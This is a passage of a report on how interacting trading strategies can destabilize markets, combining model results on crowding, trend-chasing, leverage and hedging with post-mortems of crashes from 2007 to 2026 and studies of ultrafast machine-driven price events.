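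The outcome therefore depends on the number of agents relative to the variety of strategies available. *From market games to real-world markets* calls the game crowded when the number of strategies the agents hold, counting duplicates, exceeds 2ᵐ⁺¹. Many agents then share the same best strategy and enter the market together. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains the other extreme. When agents have very long memories, hardly any two hold the same strategy, so neither crowds nor the opposing crowds that would cancel them form.

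According to *Minority Games* (2008), the swings are smallest when 2ᵐ/N is about 0.34, where m is the number of past rounds each agent remembers and N is the number of agents. Agents that remember five rounds have 32 possible histories, so their swings are smallest when there are about 95 agents. The swings grow with somewhat fewer or more agents, and with far more they become larger than if every agent had tossed a coin.

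In the crowded game, the recent record also can't be used to predict which side will win next. A common test of market efficiency looks for that kind of predictability, so a crowded market would pass it while fluctuating more than a market whose agents choose at random. The size of the fluctuations can also depend on the initial scores of the agents' strategies.

Free entry may keep a market close to this threshold. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm*, a 2024 review of economics and finance, explains that predictable patterns offer profits that attract newcomers when there are few agents, and losses drive some away when there are too many. The number of agents would then settle near the point where crowding begins.

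Farmer points out that the minority game includes only one of two ways to profit from other traders, which is to be in the minority. A trader can also profit by anticipating the majority and buying before it does, and Keynes's newspaper contest is about this second way.

### Chasing recent winners

In Scholl and colleagues' market, a strategy grows mainly by earning money. Traders can also abandon one strategy for another, which is much faster. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, studied what happens when they choose on the basis of recent profits. The share of traders who use strategy h is

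nₕ = e^(βUₕ) / (e^(βU₁) + e^(βU₂) + …)

where Uₕ is the strategy's latest profit, after costs. A higher β, the intensity of choice in Galla and Farmer's games, draws more traders to the latest winner.

Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, work through an example with two strategies. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to its fundamental value, and pay 1 per period for the research they need to know that value. Trend followers pay nothing and expect any gap between price and value to become 1.2 times as large. The interest rate is 10% per period, so the price gap x follows

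xₜ = n × 1.2 × xₜ₋₁ / 1.1

where n is the share of trend followers. The gap grows if n is above 11/12, or about 92%.

When the price is close to value, neither strategy makes much from trading, but fundamentalists still pay for research. The share of trend followers is then 1/(1 + e^(−β)). If β is 1, trend followers make up 73% of traders, and a small gap between price and value shrinks by 20% each period. If β is 3, they make up 95%, and the gap grows by 4% each period. The gap grows whenever β is above about 2.4.

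All three outcomes that this report distinguishes appear as β rises. Below 2.4, the price settles at its fundamental value. Between 2.4 and about 3.3, it settles at one of two wrong prices, one too high and the other too low. Above about 3.3, these two prices also become unstable, and the price cycles around one of them. At still higher values of β, it moves chaotically.

The cycles arise because accurate pricing removes the reward for research. When the price is far from value, fundamentalists earn enough to cover the cost of their research, so other traders adopt their strategy and the price falls back towards value. Research then no longer pays for itself, so traders give it up, and the next bubble can begin.

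Even perfect forecasts do not prevent price swings if they cost money. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) reviews a related model in which farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. They can buy a perfect forecast or assume for free that the last price will hold. If supply responds to price twice as strongly as demand does, prices settle only when at least a quarter of the farmers buy the forecast. But once prices are steady, the last price is a perfect forecast, so farmers who are sensitive enough to cost stop buying the forecast and the swings return.

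Prices can also keep cycling when research is free. Hommes and Wagener describe a market in which fundamentalists pay nothing for research and compete with permanent optimists and permanent pessimists. When traders always switch to the strategy that was most profitable in the latest period, the price enters a four-period cycle. All three strategies earn the same average profit over that cycle, so the fundamentalists never drive out the others.

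In another example, with four strategies, fundamentalists grow richer on average while the others lose money, as Friedman argued they would. But traders keep moving to whichever strategy won last, so the losing strategies always gain new followers. Giving traders a longer memory of profits does not solve the problem. Brock and Hommes found in *Rational Animal Spirits* that it led to instability in much the same way as raising the intensity of choice.

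### Borrowing turns buyers into sellers

The trend followers and optimists in these models have mistaken beliefs. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) leaves such traders out. Its market contains noise traders and funds that all buy when the price is below fundamental value, as Friedman wanted speculators to do. The only complication is that the funds can borrow.

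Leverage is the value of a fund's holdings divided by its own wealth. A fund with 100 of its own money and a loan of 200 can hold shares worth 300, which is a leverage of 3. If this is the most its bank allows and the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth 270 and the fund's own wealth is 70, so it may hold only 210. It then has to sell shares worth 60 at the lower price. At a maximum leverage of 10, a fall of only 5% would force it to sell almost half of its shares.

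Each fund increases its leverage as the price falls further below value. In the model, it reaches its limit when

gap = maximum leverage / aggression

where aggression measures how strongly the fund reacts to a gap. If the fundamental value is 1, a fund with an aggression of 10 and a maximum leverage of 3 reaches the limit at a price of 0.70. Above that price, the fund buys more as the stock gets cheaper and steadies the market. Below it, the fund has to sell as the price falls, which pushes the price down further and can force other funds to sell too. The same fund with the same beliefs thus changes from negative to positive feedback.

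Thurner and colleagues simulated ten funds that differed only in how aggressively they traded. When the funds could not borrow, prices were slightly less volatile than with noise traders alone. With a maximum leverage of 10, the market had sudden crashes, and all the largest price falls happened when at least one fund was at its leverage limit. Ordinary shocks could set off these crashes because the funds' accumulated debt had already made the market fragile.

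Thurner and colleagues simulated a market in which nine funds had a maximum leverage of 3 and a tenth fund's maximum varied from 1 to 10. The more the tenth fund could borrow, the more it earned for its investors, on average over 50 runs of 100,000 steps each. Higher returns attract more money, so selection by profit makes the most indebted funds dominant before a crash wipes them out. In one simulation, crashes twice destroyed all but the two least aggressive funds.

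Cautious lending can increase defaults. In one version of the model, banks lowered the maximum leverage whenever prices became more volatile. This is sensible for a bank with a single borrower, but when every bank did it, the funds all had to sell at the same time. For maximum leverage between 7 and 15, this policy caused more defaults than a fixed limit. Thurner and colleagues note that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and surrendered their shares to the bank when they failed. The bank would then have to keep those shares.

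### More instruments, less stability

Borrowing increases risk, but markets also offer contracts that reduce it. For example, a farmer can buy a contract that pays out if the harvest fails. In standard theory, a market works best when it is complete, meaning it has enough of these contracts to insure against every possible outcome, so adding more should improve it.

In *Eroding market stability by proliferation of financial instruments*, Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo (2009) tested this in a model where banks sell contracts that deliver different amounts of a stock depending on which of many possible outcomes occurs. The banks buy or sell the stock to meet their obligations, which changes its price. A bank offers a contract only if the expected profit exceeds a premium for the risk.

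At first, adding contracts calms the market. When there are more than about 4.15 contracts for each possible outcome (about 415 contracts for 100 outcomes) and banks demand almost no premium, the equilibrium price hardly fluctuates. But under these conditions, a tiny change in the premium hugely changes how many contracts the banks sell. When the banks learn from past profits instead of starting at the equilibrium, their sales of different contracts begin to fluctuate together and the price becomes volatile again.

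Caccioli and colleagues argue that competition leads markets towards this point because it produces more contracts and lowers the premium. A companion paper, *Spiraling toward market completeness and financial instability* (2009), finds that the amount banks must trade with each other grows without limit as a market approaches completeness.

The sharp threshold depends on a simplification. When premiums differ between contracts and customers' demand is limited, sales rise gradually instead of jumping. Caccioli and colleagues also say that estimating the model's parameters for a real market would be difficult. They compare their result with May's, but note that the species in an ecosystem have been through natural selection, while new financial contracts have multiplied too fast for selection to sort them.

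Brock, Hommes and Wagener (2008) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *More hedging instruments may destabilize markets*. They took the model of traders who follow recent winners and added contracts that each pay out in only one possible outcome. These contracts could make prices more volatile and leave traders worse off on average. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that extra contracts could also destabilize two quite different model economies.

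The equations of the original model suggest one reason why insurance can destabilize a market. A trader's position is inversely proportional to the risk, so insurance that halves the risk lets the trader bet twice as much on the same forecast. This also doubles the gap in profit between winners and losers, which has the same effect as making traders twice as eager to switch strategies. According to Brock, Hommes and Wagener, whether adding a fully rational trader restores stability depends on who the other traders are and how much it costs to be rational.

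### What the models have in common with real markets

All of these markets are toy models with one stock and a handful of strategies, and their designers chose many of the parameter values. Scholl and colleagues say they chose theirs partly so that each strategy would be profitable under some conditions. The exact thresholds, such as 2.4 or 4.15, therefore don't apply directly to a real exchange.

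The models reproduce several features of real prices that are hard to explain if prices change only in response to news. One is fat tails: extreme price changes are much more common than a bell curve would predict. On a bell curve, a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a fall of three. In real stock prices, doubling the size of a large fall makes it only about eight times rarer. Thurner and colleagues' simulated market matches this figure when maximum leverage is about 7.5.

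Another is clustered volatility, in which turbulent days tend to follow one another. According to *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm*, value investors, trend followers and noise traders together are enough to produce both features. In Brock and Hommes's model, a little random noise makes bubbles and crashes hard to predict, as they are in real markets.

When several mechanisms produce the same pattern, you can't tell from the pattern alone which one is at work. Farmer's model generates fat tails by mixing value investors with trend followers, and Thurner's does so by letting value investors borrow. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) tries to separate the causes in a simulated exchange. More borrowing made extreme price changes more common but had almost no effect on the clustering of volatility. The clustering appeared when traders paid less attention to fundamental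 value and more to one another. It faded within about ten steps, whereas real markets can remain turbulent for months.

Direct evidence on investors is more informative and supports the assumption that people chase recent success. Hommes and Wagener cite several studies of mutual funds in which money flowed to funds that had done well and away from those that had done badly. They also cite data from the investment company Vanguard on people starting to save for retirement, who put 58% of their money into shares in 1992 and 74% in 2000, after years of rising prices. By 2002, after the crash, the figure was 54%.

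In a survey from early 2000, half of individual investors considered the stock market overvalued and fewer than 10% considered it undervalued. Hommes and Wagener fitted a model with fundamentalists and trend followers to yearly data on large American companies. Their estimates suggest that good news about the internet started the late-1990s boom and that trend following may have strongly amplified it.

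*Strategies used as spectroscopy of financial markets reveal new stylized facts* (2011) used records from a market with separate shares for domestic and international investors. Individuals who traded the domestic shares lost money on average, however often they traded. The other groups, which included institutions, earned less the more they traded. Friedman expected persistent losers to disappear. In Farmer's analogy, they can remain as long as new money keeps arriving, and other strategies profit from their losses.

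None of these studies measures a community matrix, which would require knowing how growth in one strategy changes the returns of the others. Scholl and colleagues say this requires records of who traded with whom, which most researchers cannot obtain. Regulators may have access to every participant's balance sheet. If so, they could track how much money follows each strategy and watch for rich trend followers alongside poor value investors, the combination that preceded the worst turbulence in the simulation.

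## Post-mortems of crashes among trading programs

The designers of a simulated market know every trader's rule, so they can tell why the market crashed. Investigators of a real crash have to infer the cause from the trades. They have come closest to a full explanation with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because it began in a contract that trades on a single exchange, whose records identify the accounts on both sides of every trade.

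The contract is the E-mini, a bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, and in May 2010 it represented about $55,000 of shares. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) used the exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The report and the paper are not independent, because the regulators based part of theirs on an early version of the paper, and all four economists worked for the CFTC at some point, as employees or contractors.

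### Thirty-six minutes in May

Investors were already nervous that day about whether Greece could pay its debts, and by mid-afternoon the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also withdrawing from the E-mini. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser on how the inquiry worked, reports that waiting buy orders covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40 pm Eastern time. Traders could see only the orders close to the current price, which held steady for most of the day, so the market looked normal while most of the buy orders disappeared.

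At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, by Posner, summarises a New York Times article that identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Within the previous year the company had made another sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number this time.

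Tying sales to volume usually makes sense because a busy market can absorb more. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contract among themselves. If one trader sells a contract to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by two, though only one trader ends up holding the contract.

Suppose that other people's business accounts for B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands g times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09(B + gs) in the next. Its sales then settle at

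0.09B / (1 − 0.09g)

If B is 6,000 contracts a minute, roughly the E-mini's usual pace, the program's sales settle at about 590 contracts a minute when each one changes hands once, 980 when each changes hands five times, and 5,400 when each does so ten times. If each contract changes hands more than 11.1 times, sales never settle. At 12 times, they grow by more than 8% every minute because the program keeps selling in response to the volume its own sales generate.

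The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen and a half minutes, or about 2,600 a minute. In this simple model, it would sell at that pace if background trade were at its usual level and each contract changed hands nearly nine times, or if each contract changed hands once and everyone else traded more than four times as much as usual, as frightened investors might. So we can't tell from the pace of the sale how much of the acceleration came from the loop.

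Fast traders were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts took part in almost a third of the day's trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them. They could not keep what the program was selling, and after a few minutes they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the program for the same buyers. Arbitrageurs took on many more contracts, probably buying E-minis while selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

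By 2:45 hardly anyone else was buying. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. They were passing contracts around among themselves, which Kirilenko and colleagues call a "hot potato" effect. The whole market was trading at nearly forty times its usual pace, and the price fell another 1.7%. The price had already dropped by more than 3% when this burst of trading, the most famous part of the crash, began. The burst had almost no time to speed up the selling program, which followed the previous minute's volume, because trading stopped a second later.

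A circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast, stopped the crash. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 index points, more than the 6 the exchange allowed, so its system halted trades for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the halt. Waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts at that point. When trading resumed the price steadied, and five seconds later it began to climb. It had fallen 6.4% since 2:32, and by 3:06 it had regained nearly all of that.

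The program kept selling throughout the first part of the recovery. It sold its last 40,000 contracts by 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute, more than twice as fast as it had sold while the price was falling. The price rose anyway because buyers had come back, so heavy selling alone cannot explain the crash.

### The second crash, in shares

The worst prices of the day came after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms told Berman's colleagues that prices were moving so fast that their systems hit risk and loss limits, and that they could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error. They cut back or stopped trading because they could not trade on bad data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right.

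Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, had posted these placeholder prices only to meet a duty to quote something. Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Berman asks why nobody in the market found $25 million to buy it at the 23% discount. The chance to profit should attract buyers and correct such errors, but the firms best placed to buy didn't trust the price.

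Trading pauses helped the futures market during the crash but hurt the stock market. All futures trading stopped for the same five seconds, so buyers and sellers could place orders again before the next trade. In the stock market, each firm paused on its own trigger. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but it removed that firm's buy orders and made the market thinner for those still trading.

### Whether the fast traders made it worse

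The regulators' report describes fast traders who first bought from the program and then added to the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues changed their verdict on these traders over the years. In May 2011 they wrote that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". By May 2014 they had written that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, they assign no blame, and they report in the summary that the fast traders' pattern did not change when prices fell.

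The 2011 version had already reported this. The economists kept the finding and dropped the conclusion they had drawn from it.

The finding comes from measuring how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second. On the three days before the crash, the fast traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, then began to reverse about ten seconds later. By the 2011 estimates, a rise of one tick, the smallest step in price, went with an increase of about 32 contracts in their holdings within the same second. The slower market makers cut theirs by about 14. While prices were falling on 6 May, the relationship between holdings and price changed for the market makers but showed no statistically significant change for the fast traders.

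The test covered only thirteen minutes of violent trading, so it could have missed a change in the fast traders' behavior. Even if they followed the same rule as before, its effect could have been different in a crash. They traded in the direction of a price move for a few seconds, then against it. On ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that accept someone else's waiting offer, but 58% of the last 100 such purchases before the price moved up a step, taking what was left at the old price just before it disappeared. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this speeds up price changes slightly in a calm market and can amplify the movement in a falling one. They could not measure what it cost other traders, because the CFTC had by then cut off academics' access to the data.

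The profits and losses from that afternoon help test Friedman's claim that traders who destabilize prices lose money. The fast traders sold into the fall, yet by the 2011 estimates they appear to have done even better on 6 May than on the days before. The market makers, who bought as the price dropped, appear to have lost heavily, and about half of them closed their positions and left. Losses therefore removed some of the traders who had been resisting the fall. The arbitrageurs and others in their category fit Friedman's account better, because they added about 70,000 contracts during the fall and rebound and may have profited from buying at low prices.

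The discussion so far covers futures. In shares, Berman reports that 17 fast-trading firms took about as much liquidity as they supplied. They became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in step with the rest of the market, and traded far less afterwards. Berman concludes that they neither caused the wave of selling nor steadied prices.

### Rival explanations

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' account did not persuade everyone in the business. *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (Biesenbach and Cipriani, 2012), a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes two other explanations.

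The first account, from Easley and co-authors, starts before the big sale. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people, who tend to trade on one side only, so a lopsided flow of orders is a warning. Easley and co-authors built a measure of this imbalance, which reached its highest level ever at 2:30, two minutes before the program started. On this account, market makers left because they believed they were losing to better-informed traders. That would explain why buy orders had been thinning out since the morning, which the program could not have caused. This does not show that the market would have crashed without the program.

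Madhavan blames the scattering of trade across many exchanges, which leaves fewer orders on each. His measure is the sum of the squares of the exchanges' market shares, so it is 1 if one exchange has all the trade and 0.1 if ten split it equally. Shares whose trading was more scattered in the month before the crash fell further during it. Scattering can explain only the second stage of the crash, since the E-mini trades on a single exchange.

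The details of the sale are in dispute too. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the big seller only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were sent to trade at once. They also suggest that the link between the E-mini and the main fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. If so, arbitrageurs could no longer safely buy one and sell the other, and the futures market lost its largest remaining group of buyers.

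In 2015 American prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash. He had been using a program to post large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a deception called spoofing. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders made the selling pressure on 6 May look heavier than it was, but he had switched the program off a few minutes before the price reached its lowest point. He had also used it on many other days without the market crashing.

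Most of these accounts are compatible. A market that has lost most of its buyers can crash after a sale it would have absorbed a week earlier, and several things may have driven the buyers away. The evidence is good enough to reconstruct the order of events, but not to determine how much each cause contributed.

### August 2007: many funds with the same shares

The funds that ran into trouble in August 2007 used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short. They bought shares they expected to do well and sold short those they expected to do badly, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. People considered these funds safe because a fund that holds equal amounts on both sides hardly depends on the market as a whole. But many of the funds held similar positions. This made them prone to correlated behaviour, in which agents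 act alike at the same time because they share models, data or rules.

From Monday 6 August to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral or a manager ordered a cut in risk. A fund closes its positions by selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has sold short. This pushes the first group's prices down and the second group's up, so every other fund with the same positions loses on both.

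Losses then force the other indebted funds to close positions too, as in the leverage model of the previous section, except that here a fund loses on both the shares it owns and the shares it has sold short. If a fund has 100 of its own money, owns shares worth 400 and has sold short shares worth 400, a 1% move against it on each side loses it 8. With a leverage limit of eight, it must then close positions worth 64.

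Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type with the same leverage. It lost about 25% of its money in the three days from 7 August, then gained about 24% on Friday the 10th, so a fund that closed its positions on Thursday night took the loss and missed the rebound.

In later work using transaction records, Khandani and Lo identify a small unwinding on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. They also simulated a market maker, which made money before and after that week but lost money during it. From this they infer that real market makers began to withdraw on 8 August. This is the same retreat of buyers that Berman found in 2010, but spread over days. Khandani and Lo estimate that the wider disturbance began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

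The evidence comes from simulated portfolios, not from records of which fund sold what. Who sold first and why are still guesses, and another cause that affected all these funds on the same days could have produced similar patterns.

No exchange intervened. The American stock market as a whole rose on the first three of those four days, so a circuit breaker tied to the index would not have tripped. The selling eased once the funds had shrunk, and Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one of the damaged funds.

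### Bonds in 2014 and cryptocurrencies in 2025

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most liquid in the world, had a sudden spike in prices rather than a crash. Weak retail sales figures had already moved the market that morning. Between 9:33 and 9:45, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and came back, without any news to explain it. The fall in yield meant a price rise of a little over 1%, which is very large for such bonds in so short a time.

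Five American agencies published a joint report in 2015 and found no single cause. Automated trading firms kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while the banks that deal in bonds widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. The market turned when sellers returned, without a trading halt. To Kirilenko and colleagues, the event showed that the 2010 crash was not a one-off, and they suggest that such episodes may belong to a "new normal".

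The obvious trigger for the cryptocurrency crash of Friday 10 October 2025 was President Trump's announcement of an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from around $122,000 earlier in the day to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes. Over 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money, affecting about 1.6 million accounts.

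The exchanges' software amplified the crash. A trader who puts up $100 to hold $2,000 worth of a coin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 5%, so the exchange's program sells the position before that happens. Each sale lowers the price further and triggers the forced sale of other traders' positions. The program sells automatically, so no lender can decide to wait.

When a position loses more than its owner put up and the exchange's reserves run short, some exchanges close winning trades on the other side because no solvent loser is left to pay them. This protects the exchange but can hurt a cautious trader. Someone who owns one coin and has bet against another as insurance may lose that insurance in the middle of a crash, and then has reason to sell the coin they own too.

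Exchanges also valued collateral at the prices on their own markets. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, and traders who had pledged it as collateral lost positions as a result. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. Cryptocurrency markets never close and have no common circuit breaker, so the selling lasted until the programs had closed the weakest positions and buyers came in. Bitcoin regained only part of its loss that night.

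### A slower version in November 2026

Similar feedback can run for weeks. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which relays a Bloomberg report of late November 2026, attributes part of that autumn's share sales to funds that follow fixed rules. Volatility-control funds, one such group, hold fewer shares when prices swing more. A fund that aims for yearly swings of 10% has to sell half its shares if the market's swings grow from 10% to 20%. These funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, as each round of larger swings triggered more sales. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index was moving by 3% to 6% on some days. Goldman Sachs's trading desk expected trend-following funds to sell another $68 billion of shares within five trading days.

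The figures show that the funds sold because of the swings. It is harder to tell how much their sales added to the swings, since investors were also worried about trade tensions and the prices of AI companies. The same rule will give the funds room to buy once the market calms down.

### Knight Capital: one broken program

Some disasters among trading programs come from a fault at a single firm rather than from the programs' interaction. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software on its servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused an old signal, which on that server activated a function Knight had stopped using years before. The function sent orders to fill a customer's request, but it no longer received a count of the shares bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the request was filled.

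The server turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight's staff did not know where the fault was, and they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million, survived on emergency money from investors, and merged with a rival the next year.

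Knight's program would have lost money against almost any set of opponents, because it kept trading regardless of the trades it had already made. The other traders behaved normally, Knight bore most of the damage, and switching off its machines stopped the losses. Better testing by Knight would have prevented them. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 had no fault of this kind and did what its users had told it to do. In a test against an ordinary day's market, the sale would have taken over two hours. To discover the danger, its users would have had to test it against other firms' traders, including fast traders who recycle contracts and buyers who leave the market.

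### What the crashes have in common

| Case | Trigger | Amplifier | Size | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, August 2007 | Probably one fund's forced sale | Losses that made similar funds sell; market makers withdrew | About 25% of capital in a simulated fund | Four days at its worst | Funds had shrunk; prices rebounded |
| US shares and futures, 6 May 2010 | A $4.1 billion sale in a nervous market | Sales tied to volume; fast traders' selling; buyers withdrew | 6.4% in the E-mini, far more in some shares | 36 minutes | A five-second pause; buyers returned |
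| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | None that investigators could name | Smaller orders and wider price gaps | 0.16 percentage points of yield | 12 minutes | Sellers returned |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Tariff announcement | Exchanges' automatic sales of indebted positions | $19 billion of closed positions | Under an hour at its worst | Weakest positions gone; buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 (contrast) | Faulty installation | The firm's own attempted repair | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | Knight switched the program off |

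In the four market crashes, traders who normally take the other side offered less or left just when they were needed more. Their pullback matters more than the trigger, which ranged from a presidential announcement to no identifiable cause. Market makers and fast traders can smooth out small imbalances because they expect to pass on what they buy within seconds or minutes. In 2010 they together never held more than 6,000 contracts, against a sale of 75,000. Their trading volume made the market look deep, but it reflected how quickly they passed contracts on rather than how many they would keep.

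Where investigators could identify what amplified a crash, it was usually a rule that protected whoever used it. Lenders cap borrowing, funds cut risk after a loss, exchanges close positions before they go bad, and firms stop trading when prices look wrong. Under each rule, a price move triggers a new order or the withdrawal of an existing one. Such a rule works well as long as few others reach their limits at once.

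Most traders survived these crashes, and in 2010 and 2014 prices returned close to where they had started within the hour. In the terms of the first section, the market persisted and came back after a violent swing. The recovery did not help those who sold Procter & Gamble at the bottom, or whose positions an exchange closed at a price that was gone minutes later. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010, but did not cancel sales at prices that were 50% too low.

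Post-mortems like these can't show how likely a crash is, because investigators study only cases that ended in one. A feature that appears in every crash may also appear on every quiet day. For example, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the 2010 crash with the three days before it and found that the fast traders followed the same pattern on those quiet days. If the researchers had studied only 6 May, the day of the crash, that pattern would have looked like a cause.

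In the twelve months before the crash, traders ran two other programs in the E-mini that sold at least as many contracts in a single day as the big sale did, and neither set off a flash crash. Three sales are far too few to estimate how often such sales cause crashes, and at least one of the other two programs used a gentler rule. But the comparison does show that the four cases leave out every large sale, crowded strategy and tariff announcement that the market absorbed without anyone writing a report about it.

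## How often automated markets break, and how far AI agents trade in them

Most price crashes are too small and too short for anyone to investigate. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 crashes and upward spikes that ended before a person could react, found in millisecond price records from US stock exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011. That is about 14 on an average trading day. If the records covered 5,000 stocks, the average stock would have had one roughly every 16 months.

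### Events too fast for people

Under the definition in Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, the price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A $50 share that fell to $49.55 in a dozen steps within a second would count, but one that fell to $45 in a single step would not.

The researchers' earlier preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, describes an abrupt change in the pattern at durations of about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Longer events fit a market in which people and machines trade together, while the preprint attributes the shorter ones, which are frequent, to machines alone.

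Johnson attributes them to crowding. A program that must act within milliseconds has time for only a few simple strategies, so many programs end up using the same one. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson calls the result a "cyber mob". Crowding may not require many programs. In the minority game, it begins at roughly three agents per possible history. Agents with time to consider only the last two outcomes have four possible histories, so they would begin to crowd at about a dozen agents.

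Other researchers doubt that such a crash requires a crowd of traders. Suppose buyers are waiting for 200 shares at $50.00 and another 200 at each cent below that. One careless order to sell 10,000 shares would fill the buy orders at fifty prices and lower the share price by about 1% in a few milliseconds. This drop would meet the definition even though it involved only one seller and no feedback.

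In a 2018 paper, Braun and other physicists found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the mini flash crashes they studied. If the same holds for Johnson's events, at most about 7,400 of the 18,520 could be due to crowding. Golub, Keane and Poon had earlier blamed market rules, in particular a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the waiting orders on one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere.

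A newer study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), compares several years and finds that liquidity is the main factor in causing these events, and that they follow a similar pattern from year to year. Price recovery varies more, which the researchers attribute to the mood of the market. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the events in their study had fully reversed after the next hundred trades.

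Johnson and colleagues also suspected a link with the 2008 financial crisis. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) repeats the suggestion and notes that the volatility of market indices seemed to rise with the cumulative number of these events. But a cumulative count can only go up, so it will appear to track anything else that rose over the same years. A crisis also brings more large orders and fewer waiting orders, which would produce more of these events even if the events did nothing to cause the crisis.

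### Breakdowns before and after fast trading

A fall of 0.8% that lasts under a second costs most investors little. In *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, Gao and Mizrach (2016) counted a more serious failure, an extreme price fall that reverses within the same trading day. On an average day between 1993 and 2013, 1.03% of stocks had one. From 2010 to 2013, the average was 0.34%. In a market of 5,000 stocks, that would be about 50 stocks a day over the whole period and 17 a day from 2010 to 2013. Extreme rises that reversed were just as common as falls.

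Breakdowns occurred in every year the two economists examined, including the early 1990s, when people still made most of the trading decisions. Outside the financial crisis, breakdowns became rarer as programs took over those decisions. If competition among fast programs were enough to make a market break down, breakdowns should have become more common.

The direction of these figures is more certain than their level. In the working paper of the same title, Gao and Mizrach put the daily average for 1993 to 2011 at 0.64%. Adding two more years of data can't explain the rise to 1.03%. Breakdowns would have had to average nearly 5% a day in 2012 and 2013, which were calm years, so the method must have changed. Crash counts from different studies are likely to differ by this much because of definitions alone.

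But they also found that breakdowns are more likely on days when fast trading surges and when stocks begin to move together. Past levels of fast trading also help to predict how closely stocks will move together. So fast trading may be associated with fewer breakdowns over the years but more on particular days, and a long-run average would hide the increase on those days.

### Steady in one stock, less so in many

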